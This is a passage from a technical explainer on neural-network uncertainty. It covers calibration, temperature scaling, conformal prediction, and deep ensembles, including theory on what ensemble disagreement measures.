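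One metric can also improve without the other. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a small language model more accurate and slightly lowered its ECE, because accuracy moved closer to confidence. AUROC barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.809, so the model's confidence was hardly better at identifying its mistakes.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

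$$p_T(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.94 at $T=1$ and 0.74 at $T=2$. The other two classes rise from 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.16 and 0.10. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The analyst keeps the weights fixed and chooses the $T$ with the lowest NLL on examples set aside for fitting, which takes a fraction of a second.

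In a linear classifier, weight growth late in training multiplies all the logits by a common factor, so dividing them by the temperature $T$ can undo this scaling.

The best temperature for the overconfident network in the table is about 2.05. At that temperature, its confidence falls to 90% on easy inputs and 75% on hard ones. Its ECE falls from 0.145 to 0.07, and its NLL falls from 0.557 to 0.441, which is better than the first network's. But it is now underconfident on easy inputs and still overconfident on hard ones, because the best temperature is 1.6 for easy inputs and 3.5 for hard ones.

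AUROC stays at 0.73 because, with two classes, temperature can't change how the inputs rank by confidence. With more classes, the ranking can change a little. For example, two inputs with logits (3, 0, −10) and (4, 0, 0) have top probabilities of 95% and 96% at $T=1$, but 82% and 79% at $T=2$.

Temperature scaling became the standard baseline after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the larger networks of the time were much less well calibrated than older ones. Most of their networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. They compared temperature scaling with several more flexible corrections, including matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits.

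| Network and data | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5.5% | 1.9% | did not converge |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Averaging network, Reuters news (8 classes) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and it overfitted the 5,000 validation images of CIFAR-100. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors came out nearly equal, so a single factor shared by all classes could correct most of the miscalibration.

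In their experiments, ECE was higher in networks that were deeper, wider or trained with weaker weight decay, though the researchers did not claim that these factors caused the increase. Late in training on CIFAR-100, their network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the same images rose, the same pattern that Soudry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10.

### Calibration of current models

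Not all networks are as overconfident as those studied in 2017. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that newer designs, such as the Vision Transformer (ViT), were accurate and well calibrated. Pretraining on up to 300 times as many images made models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration.

More recent models can be underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found systematic underconfidence on ImageNet in three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021. For an underconfident network the fitted temperature is below 1, which sharpens the probabilities, so flattening them on the assumption that the network is overconfident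 makes calibration worse.

The ImageNet results did not hold for medical images. On four medical data sets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers of either generation, and temperature scaling helped much more on skin images than on the other three. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same group in which temperature scaling cut ECE by 85 to 95% on cervical cell images without changing how well the models separated the classes.

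For language models, calibration depends heavily on the stage of training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models did as well as large ones. Many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics, and base models that did so were underconfident.

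Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the cross-entropy loss. A model that is right 60% of the time at 70% confidence could lower its loss by giving its most likely answer slightly less probability, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, which is hard if the answer depends on a long calculation. It also doesn't apply to training on human preferences, which uses a different objective. In one family of models, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version with additional preference training did not.

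In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how instruction tuning changes calibration on 22,267 factual questions. They used the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence. Across five pairs of models, the tuned model gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence as its base model. ECE for Mistral-Nemo-12B rose from 0.017 to 0.264, partly because accuracy fell from 57.7% to 47.6%. If the tuned model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 74%, up from about 58%, so higher confidence explains more of the rise in ECE than lower accuracy does. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that tuning can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

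A single temperature is less useful for a language model than for a classifier with one fixed task. According to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), the best temperature for one data set transfers poorly to others. Fixing calibration also doesn't necessarily help a model abstain on the right questions. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a temperature of about 47.9, fitted to confidences that a model had stated in words, compressed values between 0.5 and 1 to between 0.50 and 0.62. This did not change their order, so a rule that rejects the least confident tenth of answers would still reject the same ones.

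### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction. The analyst picks an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and takes $n$ labelled examples that she has not used for training or for fitting the temperature.

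1. She computes a score $s_i=1-p(y_i\mid x_i)$ for each example, which is high if the network gave the correct label a low probability.
2. She sorts the scores and takes the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom as the threshold $\hat q$. With 99 examples, this is the 90th.
3. For a new input, she returns every label whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. Probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 then give a set of one label, and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 give a set of three. The guarantee is

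$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1}$$

where $C(x)$ is the set and the upper bound assumes that no scores tie. The proof needs only that the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, in which case the correct label is in the set.

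This argument doesn't require a good network. If the scores were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, but with ten classes the sets would contain about nine labels on average.

The 90% is an average over inputs. If the sets contain the correct label 99% of the time for the easiest nine tenths of inputs and only 9% of the time for the rest, overall coverage is still 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. To reduce this imbalance, they describe another score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one.

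The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples. With 99 examples and no tied scores, the long-run coverage of one deployed system varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, or 1.3 points with 500 examples. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage in deployment can therefore fall below the nominal level.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested this on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Coverage held on familiar test data but failed on images from a new domain. It also failed when only the class proportions changed, because coverage differed between classes. Labelled examples from the new domain can restore coverage. For cases without such labels, *Coverage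 Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) used the classifier's own predictions as substitutes. This recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

### Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling has a similar problem under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, on four satellite and aerial classification tasks. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features and fitted its temperature on 400 clean images. Simulated cloud of medium severity lowered average accuracy from 84% to 34%. Under this cloud, temperature scaling slightly raised ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose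 encoders. Under the heaviest corruption, rejecting the least confident tenth of predictions hardly improved accuracy on the rest, so low confidence was no longer a useful sign of error.

Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues found that it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures. EVA is underconfident on clean pictures, so temperature scaling raises its confidence on all pictures, including those too corrupted for it to classify.

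Choosing the model that is best calibrated on clean data may not help either. Minderer and colleagues found that such models also tended to be the best calibrated on altered versions of ImageNet. But in the satellite experiments, the encoders' calibration rankings on clean and clouded images were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. The two studies used different models and images, so a ranking on clean data needs to be checked on data with the shift the analyst expects.

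Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so it can't distinguish between inputs that have the same logits. Suppose the clothing classifier gives logits of 4, 1 and 0 both to a blurred photograph of a coat and to a close-up of tree bark. The top class gets 94% for both images at $T=1$ and 74% for both at $T=2$. Any temperature that lowers the confidence on the bark lowers it equally on the coat. Split conformal prediction with the softmax score also returns the same set of labels for both images, and for the bark every label in it is wrong. To tell the images apart, the analyst needs information that the logits don't contain, such as how far the network's internal features are from those of the training images, or what other networks that fit the same data predict.

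## Train an ensemble

If one network gives a blurred coat and a piece of tree bark the same logits, a second network trained from a different random start may still tell them apart. A deep ensemble trains several networks of the same design separately on the same data and averages their predictions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian methods that needs few changes to ordinary training.

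### The recipe

1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy for a classifier.
2. Give $M$ networks independent random starting weights. The recommended default is $M=5$.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order. The networks don't interact, so they can train in parallel.
4. Run all $M$ networks on each new input and average their probabilities.

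The original recipe also included an optional step called adversarial training, which adds a copy of each training example with every input value shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

For regression, each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ instead of a single number, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian:

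$$\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For a given error $y-\mu$, this is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error, so the network learns to output a large variance where its training errors are large. The ensemble's prediction is then a mixture of $M$ Gaussians with equal weights, which has mean and variance

$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m,\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2$$

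Suppose three members forecast tomorrow's temperature.

| Member | Mean (°C) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 1 |
| C | 24 | 4 |

The ensemble's mean is 21, and its variance is $(365+401+580)/3-441\approx7.67$. Splitting the variance as before gives an aleatoric part of $(4+1+4)/3=3$ and an epistemic part of $(4+1+9)/3\approx4.67$. Most of the uncertainty in this forecast therefore comes from disagreement between the members.

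Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easy to compute. Here the 95% interval runs from 15.6 to 26.4 degrees. Member B alone gives 18.0 to 22.0, which excludes member C's predicted mean. The single Gaussian loses some detail, because it peaks at 21 while the mixture peaks near 20.

### The 2016 results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of five small networks on ten regression data sets and compared the results with published ones for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. The ensembles had the lower NLL on eight of the ten, although several of the differences were within the margin of error. The gap was clear on a data set on building energy use, where the ensemble scored 1.38 and dropout 1.99. But the ensembles' typical error, measured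 as root mean squared error (RMSE), was higher on eight of the ten. The researchers attributed this to the training loss, which rewards accurate predicted variances as well as accurate means.

A common shortcut is to train several networks on squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the only measure of uncertainty. On a toy problem with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, doing this with five networks worked less well than training the networks to predict a variance.

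For ImageNet they varied the number of members.

| Members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 22.2% | 20.5% | 19.1% | 18.7% |
| NLL | 0.959 | 0.867 | 0.809 | 0.789 |

Another experiment tested digit classifiers on pictures of letters. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose as members were added, while some predictions from Monte Carlo dropout stayed nearly certain. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so checking for disagreement would not have shown that it was not a digit.

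### How many members

On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks achieved 88% of the reduction in NLL that an ensemble of ten did. Gillis and Trappenberg say that five is the common choice and that returns diminish beyond it. More members can be worthwhile when data are scarce and networks take little compute to train. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) trained ensembles on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and found that most metrics stopped improving at about 15 members.

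Those figures are for the averaged prediction. Estimating disagreement takes more members, because it is a variance. If the members' means for an input are independent draws from a Gaussian, the epistemic formula underestimates its variance by a third on average with three members and by a fifth with five. The estimate is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 71% of its average for five members and 32% for twenty. If two unrelated inputs have the same true epistemic variance, five members will give estimates that differ by a factor of two or more about half the time. An analyst who ranks individual inputs by disagreement therefore has more reason to go beyond five members than one who only wants a better averaged prediction.

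### Different starts or different data

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a bootstrap sample, which draws $N$ examples with replacement from the $N$ available and so contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and that random initial weights and shuffled training data made the members varied enough.

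If each ensemble member has its own validation examples and trains on the rest, the ensemble uses all the data, but no examples remain for testing the complete ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) compares ways of holding out data on image, graph, table and text classification. Separate validation sets worked worst for deciding when to stop training. A shared set usually worked best, because all members could be stopped when the ensemble's loss stopped improving. The members then trained for longer than they would have if stopped individually, and the ensemble had a lower error rate and NLL on all four tasks. For fitting a temperature, holding out 1–5% of the data usually worked best.

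Starting every member from the same pretrained network removes much of the variety that random starts provide. In the earlier model with two weights, members that started from the same weights would make the same prediction at $(1,-1)$, whatever the order of the examples. Fine-tuned deep networks can still differ because of shuffling and a newly initialised output layer. There is little direct evidence on how much they differ, though Gillis and Trappenberg cite work on large models in which implicit weight sharing made nominally independent members behave like far fewer. Someone who fine-tunes five copies of one model should measure how often they disagree before relying on their disagreement. Starting from separately pretrained networks is safer but requires repeating pretraining, the step that takes the most compute.

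### Averaging probabilities or logits

An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities never has a higher NLL than its members have on average. *JUCAL* shows this from the convexity of the negative logarithm. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their NLLs are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, as it does here.

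Averaging logits, like averaging probabilities, always improves on the average member. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, studied a family of averaging rules that includes both, and proved that only these two and the rules between them have this guarantee.

Averaging probabilities and averaging logits differ most when one member is much more confident than another. If two members give a class 99% and 40%, averaging the probabilities gives 70% and averaging the logits gives 89%. Logit averaging gives extra weight to confident members, which helps only if their confidence is justified. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined models for different kinds of input and found that logit averaging was the most accurate method at every ensemble size. Plain probability averaging was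 the least accurate. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) combined a standard model with one trained for robustness and found that the choice hardly affected accuracy on familiar data. One practical advantage of probability averaging is that the split into average member entropy and disagreement holds exactly only for averaged probabilities.

### Calibrate after averaging

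Calibrating each member and then averaging their predictions can make the ensemble badly underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery measured this effect on CIFAR-100 with the full training set.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
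| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. After temperature scaling, the members' confidence was close to their accuracy of 71%. The ensemble's confidence was therefore at most about 71%, but its accuracy was 78%. Without scaling, the members were overconfident, and averaging removed part of the excess. So an ensemble improves calibration only if its members are overconfident.

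Underconfident members make this worse. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to lower confidence. Going from one network to 15 raised ECE from 7.3% to 13.9%, even though the Brier score improved. Fitting a temperature after averaging lowered ECE to 3.2%. An underconfident ensemble has a held-out accuracy above its confidence and a fitted temperature below 1, which they found in all their experiments.

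Fitting the temperature to the ensemble's loss matters more than when the temperature is applied. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found little difference between applying a shared temperature before averaging and after. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found that the best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than the best ones for its members. But temperature scaling does not always help. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's experiments, a jointly fitted temperature improved ECE on three tasks and could worsen it on the graph task. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) also reports inconsistent results from adding temperature scaling to an ensemble. On a data set of crack paths, scaling the members first did much worse than averaging alone.

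### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation and storage of one network, both in training and in use. Some variants reduce this by sharing weights or training runs, which tends to make the members more alike.

BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix $W$ per layer and gives each member two short vectors, $r_m$ and $s_m$, that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_m=W\circ(r_m s_m^\top)$$

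The circle means multiplication entry by entry. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, five separate members need 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. A graphics processor can run all the members in one pass, although each still needs its own multiplications.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on tables and time series. The experiments used ten members and seven data sets, covering income, breast cancer, vowel sounds, house prices, diabetes, electricity production and daily temperature. BatchEnsemble had 16% to 26% as many weights as the deep ensemble, and its uncertainty estimates were as good overall. It did better than Monte Carlo dropout on several data sets and about as well on others.

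The ensembles differed most clearly from dropout on Californian house prices, when the researchers moved extreme values of two features from the training data to the test data. RMSE, with prices scaled from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both ensembles and to 0.54 for dropout. Average epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. Both variances were larger than the mean squared error, which was about 0.03, so both ensembles overestimated their errors on average, the deep ensemble by more. A few extreme inputs may dominate those averages, since the deep ensemble still had the better NLL.

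By contrast, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images and found that BatchEnsemble behaved almost like one network.

| Measurement | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on CIFAR-10 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| NLL on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2.55 | 2.36 | 1.68 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
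| Disagreement on house numbers (Jensen–Shannon divergence) | none | 0.010 | 0.277 |

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble's members vary too little in convolutional networks because these networks already reuse their weights across an image. They concede that this doesn't explain why Zamyatin and colleagues also found near-identical members in a plain feed-forward network trained on digits. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better results in the original BatchEnsemble paper largely to bigger networks and longer training.

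The starting values of the short vectors may matter as much. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's CIFAR-10 experiments with a shared validation set, starting the vectors' entries at random as +1 or −1, rather than close to 1, lowered BatchEnsemble's ECE from 0.058 to 0.020 and raised disagreement between members from 0.007 to 0.106. A deep ensemble had an ECE of 0.014 and a disagreement of 0.086. Blørstad and colleagues also used random signs. BatchEnsemble is therefore a reasonable choice for small networks on tabular data, but on images it needs random signs and a check that the members differ.

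Snapshot ensembles reduce training compute by getting every network from a single run. The learning rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up, and the analyst saves the weights at the end of each cycle. Each saved network still needs its own storage and its own pass at prediction time. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the saved networks typically stay in the same region of low loss, so they vary less than networks from separate runs.

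Ensemble members can also share their early layers, called the trunk, and split into separate heads near the output. The later they split, the less computation the ensemble needs and the less its members can differ. If the trunk gives the coat and the bark the same features, every head must treat them identically, so disagreement between the heads never reflects uncertainty about the features themselves. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, added a training term that pushes the heads' predictions apart. On embedded processors, this version ran faster than the other methods he tested, including full ensembles. However, adding heads does not guarantee good calibration. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) tested models that predict the energies of atomic systems and the forces in them, and the models for one material were occasionally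 miscalibrated even with 64 members.

### Check the members

Near-identical members disagree little on any input, even one unlike the training data. Their average also has almost the same held-out loss as a typical member. Zamyatin and colleagues recommend checking directly how often pairs of members predict different classes and how similar their weights are.

A member whose training has diverged has the opposite effect. If member C in the temperature example had predicted 124 degrees instead of 24, the ensemble's mean would have been 54 and its epistemic variance about 2,427. In a classifier, the damage is easier to miss. Suppose four members give the correct class 95% and a broken fifth member gives each of ten classes 10%. The ensemble still picks the right class, but its confidence drops to 78%, and disagreement is high even on familiar inputs. A temperature fitted after averaging could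 restore the confidence and hide the fault, so the analyst should compute each member's held-out loss separately and retrain any member that stands out. Medians and trimmed averages don't replace this check. The median of the three temperature forecasts would have been 20 degrees despite the fault, but Rahaman and Thiery found no consistent benefit from either method in ensembles of 30 networks.

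Even an ensemble of sound, varied members may add little. Going from one member to five lowered the average NLL on ImageNet by 0.15, which corresponds to about 16% more probability on the correct label. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports, by the same calculation, a typical gain of about 5% for regression on graphs, such as networks of connected sensors, compared with about 20% in computer vision. On one graph data set, the ensemble did not beat a trivial baseline.

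## What the disagreement of an ensemble measures

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so they disagree only because of random choices in training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. Epistemic uncertainty depends on which predictions the data leave open. The members' disagreement measures this uncertainty only if the random choices spread them over those predictions in the right proportions. Researchers dispute how far that happens.

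### Random starts as posterior samples

The Bayesian account treats the members as samples from different regions of the posterior. For linear models, this is exactly true if the labels contain no noise and each member's starting weights are drawn from the prior. Gradient descent then preserves the prior's spread in the directions that the data leave undetermined, so each trained member is a sample from the posterior. In the earlier model with two weights, such an ensemble's predictions at $(1,-1)$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, which is the Bayesian answer. If the labels are noisy, each member also needs fresh noise added to its labels and a penalty on the distance of its weights from their starting values instead of from zero.

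The result depends on these details. Starting weights with a tenth of the prior's standard deviation give a tenth of the spread. Training a linear ensemble to convergence with ordinary weight decay takes every member to the same solution, so the disagreement disappears. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that disagreement falls below the epistemic uncertainty when the training objective has only one solution. When the objective has many solutions, as for a network that fits one fixed data set exactly, disagreement is the noise in the starting weights carried through training, and a training setting determines its size. Practical ensembles lie between these cases.

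*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) analyzes very wide networks, which behave like linear models during training. The analysis uses two kernels, which are functions that take a pair of inputs and return a number.

The first kernel, $K(x,x')$, describes the network before training. It is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ of an infinitely wide network with random weights. Such a network is a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Once we know some of the function's values, a standard formula gives the exact posterior for the rest.

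The second is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step at one input changes the output at another:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')$$

In an infinitely wide network, with a suitably scaled learning rate, this kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. If the loss is the squared error, the fully trained network is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$$

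Here $f_0$ is the network's function before training, and $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets. Training corrects the errors of $f_0$ on the training inputs, and the kernel determines how those corrections spread to other inputs. All members share the same kernel and data, so every difference between them comes from $f_0$.

With a single training example $(x_1,y)$, the formula becomes $f_\infty(x)=a\,y+f_0(x)-a f_0(x_1)$, where $a=\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$. The variance across members is then

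$$K(x,x)-2a\,K(x,x_1)+a^2K(x_1,x_1)$$

A posterior with prior kernel $K$ would have $a=K(x,x_1)/K(x_1,x_1)$, which minimizes this variance. Ordinary training instead gives $a=\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$. Because the starting functions vary according to $K$ but training corrects them according to $\Theta$, the trained ensemble is not a posterior unless the two kernels are multiples of each other. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

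There are two ways to make the kernels match. The analyst can train only the last layer, which turns $\Theta$ into $K$ but leaves the hidden layers as random feature extractors. He and colleagues' own method trains all the layers and adds the missing randomness to the starting function. In an ordinary network, training can move the function by changing the hidden weights, but the starting function lacks the corresponding variance, $\Theta-K$. They supply it with a fixed random function for each member:

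$$\delta(x)=\nabla_w f(x,w_0)\cdot w^*$$

The vector $w^*$ contains a fresh random draw of the hidden weights and zeros for the last layer. Each member is trained as $f+\delta$, with $\delta$ held fixed. At initialization, $f+\delta$ has covariance $\Theta$, so in the infinite-width limit each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior with prior kernel $\Theta$. Adding $\delta$ takes negligible extra computation.

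We can calculate the difference for a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and no biases. Suppose the only training example has a target of 1, all inputs have length 1, and the network is scaled so that its output has a variance of 1 before training.

| Training | Mean at 60° from the example | Variance at 60° | Variance at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (posterior with prior $K$) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
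| All layers (ordinary ensemble) | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| All layers, with $\delta$ (posterior with prior $\Theta$) | 0.47 | 1.56 | 1.95 |

The ordinary ensemble has the same mean as one posterior and nearly the same variance as another. Its spread increases with distance from the example, as an uncertainty estimate should. The variances in the last row are larger partly because that prior has a variance of 2 instead of 1, so choosing the third method also means choosing a wider prior.

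He et al. prove that, in the infinite-width limit, adding $\delta$ never reduces the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. They also tested networks of ordinary width, first on flight delays from 2008, training on the first 700,000 records and testing on later blocks of 100,000. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test data resembled the training data, but their performance fell less on later blocks. On handwritten digits, modified ensembles of ten networks made about 0.2% more errors on new digits than ordinary ones but were much less confident when shown pictures of letters. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and shown house numbers, the modification made no clear difference.

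The analysis assumes squared error and a fixed kernel, so it does not cover networks whose hidden layers learn substantially new features. Under these assumptions, a single network's prediction can have a Bayesian interpretation that the ensemble's spread lacks. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) shows that one wide network, trained with a suitable penalty, gives the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noisy observations.

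### Random seeds and resampled data

A frequentist would ask how much the prediction would change if the network were trained again on a new training set. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates estimate this with a bootstrap. They give the training examples random weights, train several networks with different random seeds, and repeat this for several sets of weights. Every example keeps some weight, whereas an ordinary bootstrap sample usually leaves some examples out.

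The mutual information among all these networks then splits exactly into two parts. The resampling part is the disagreement between predictions from different data sets, after averaging over seeds. The seed part is the average disagreement among networks trained on the same data set. An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the seed, so it has no resampling part.

Jain and Bates ran this on four classification tasks, with ten data sets and ten seeds each, except for ImageNet, which had four of each. The ratio columns give the slope of a line fitted across test examples.

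| Task | Training examples | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ordinary ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, ResNet-18 | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, small network on pretrained features | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics, fine-tuned TinyBERT | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

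Seeds therefore accounted for most of the disagreement on all four tasks, and an ordinary ensemble ranked the test examples in much the same order as the seed part of the disagreement did. Dividing the ensemble's ratio by one plus the resampling ratio suggests that an ordinary ensemble's disagreement is between 54% and 78% of the bootstrap total.

The true contribution of resampling may be even smaller, because an average over ten seeds still contains a tenth of the seed variance, and this split counts that remainder as resampling. For small disagreements, the remainder adds about 0.10 to the ratio with ten seeds and 0.25 with four, so half of the ImageNet ratio may also come from seeds.

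To connect the bootstrap with Bayesian uncertainty, Jain and Bates prove that their total approaches the mutual information under the posterior as the number of examples $n$ grows. With two classes and a true probability $p$, both approach

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability and its variance shrinks like $1/n$. A standard deviation of 0.05 counts for about five times as much at $p=0.95$ as at $p=0.5$, because an uncertain prediction of a nearly certain outcome leaves more to learn.

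Jain and Bates warn that this guarantee weakens when data are scarce. It also requires that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine its weights, which they call tenuous assumptions for deep networks. If the data determined the weights and training converged, changing the seed would hardly matter, and nearly all of the bootstrap total would come from resampling. The large contribution from the seed suggests that these networks don't meet the theorem's second condition, so the experiments show where disagreement comes from but don't establish that it has the right size.

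The same problem affects the paper's advice that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A bigger ensemble makes the average prediction depend less on individual seeds. But seeds matter partly because several functions fit the existing data, and only more data can show which is right. In the two-weight model, all the disagreement at $(1,-1)$ comes from the seeds, yet one labelled example there would remove it.

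### Disagreement as the effect of a larger model

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) relates disagreement to the size of the networks. It studies random feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the output weights, which start at zero. Each ensemble member has its own $D$ random features, and $D$ is larger than the number of training examples $N$, so every member fits the data exactly.

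Under mild conditions on the features, the average of infinitely many such members is exactly the prediction of a single infinitely wide model. The variance of the members is therefore

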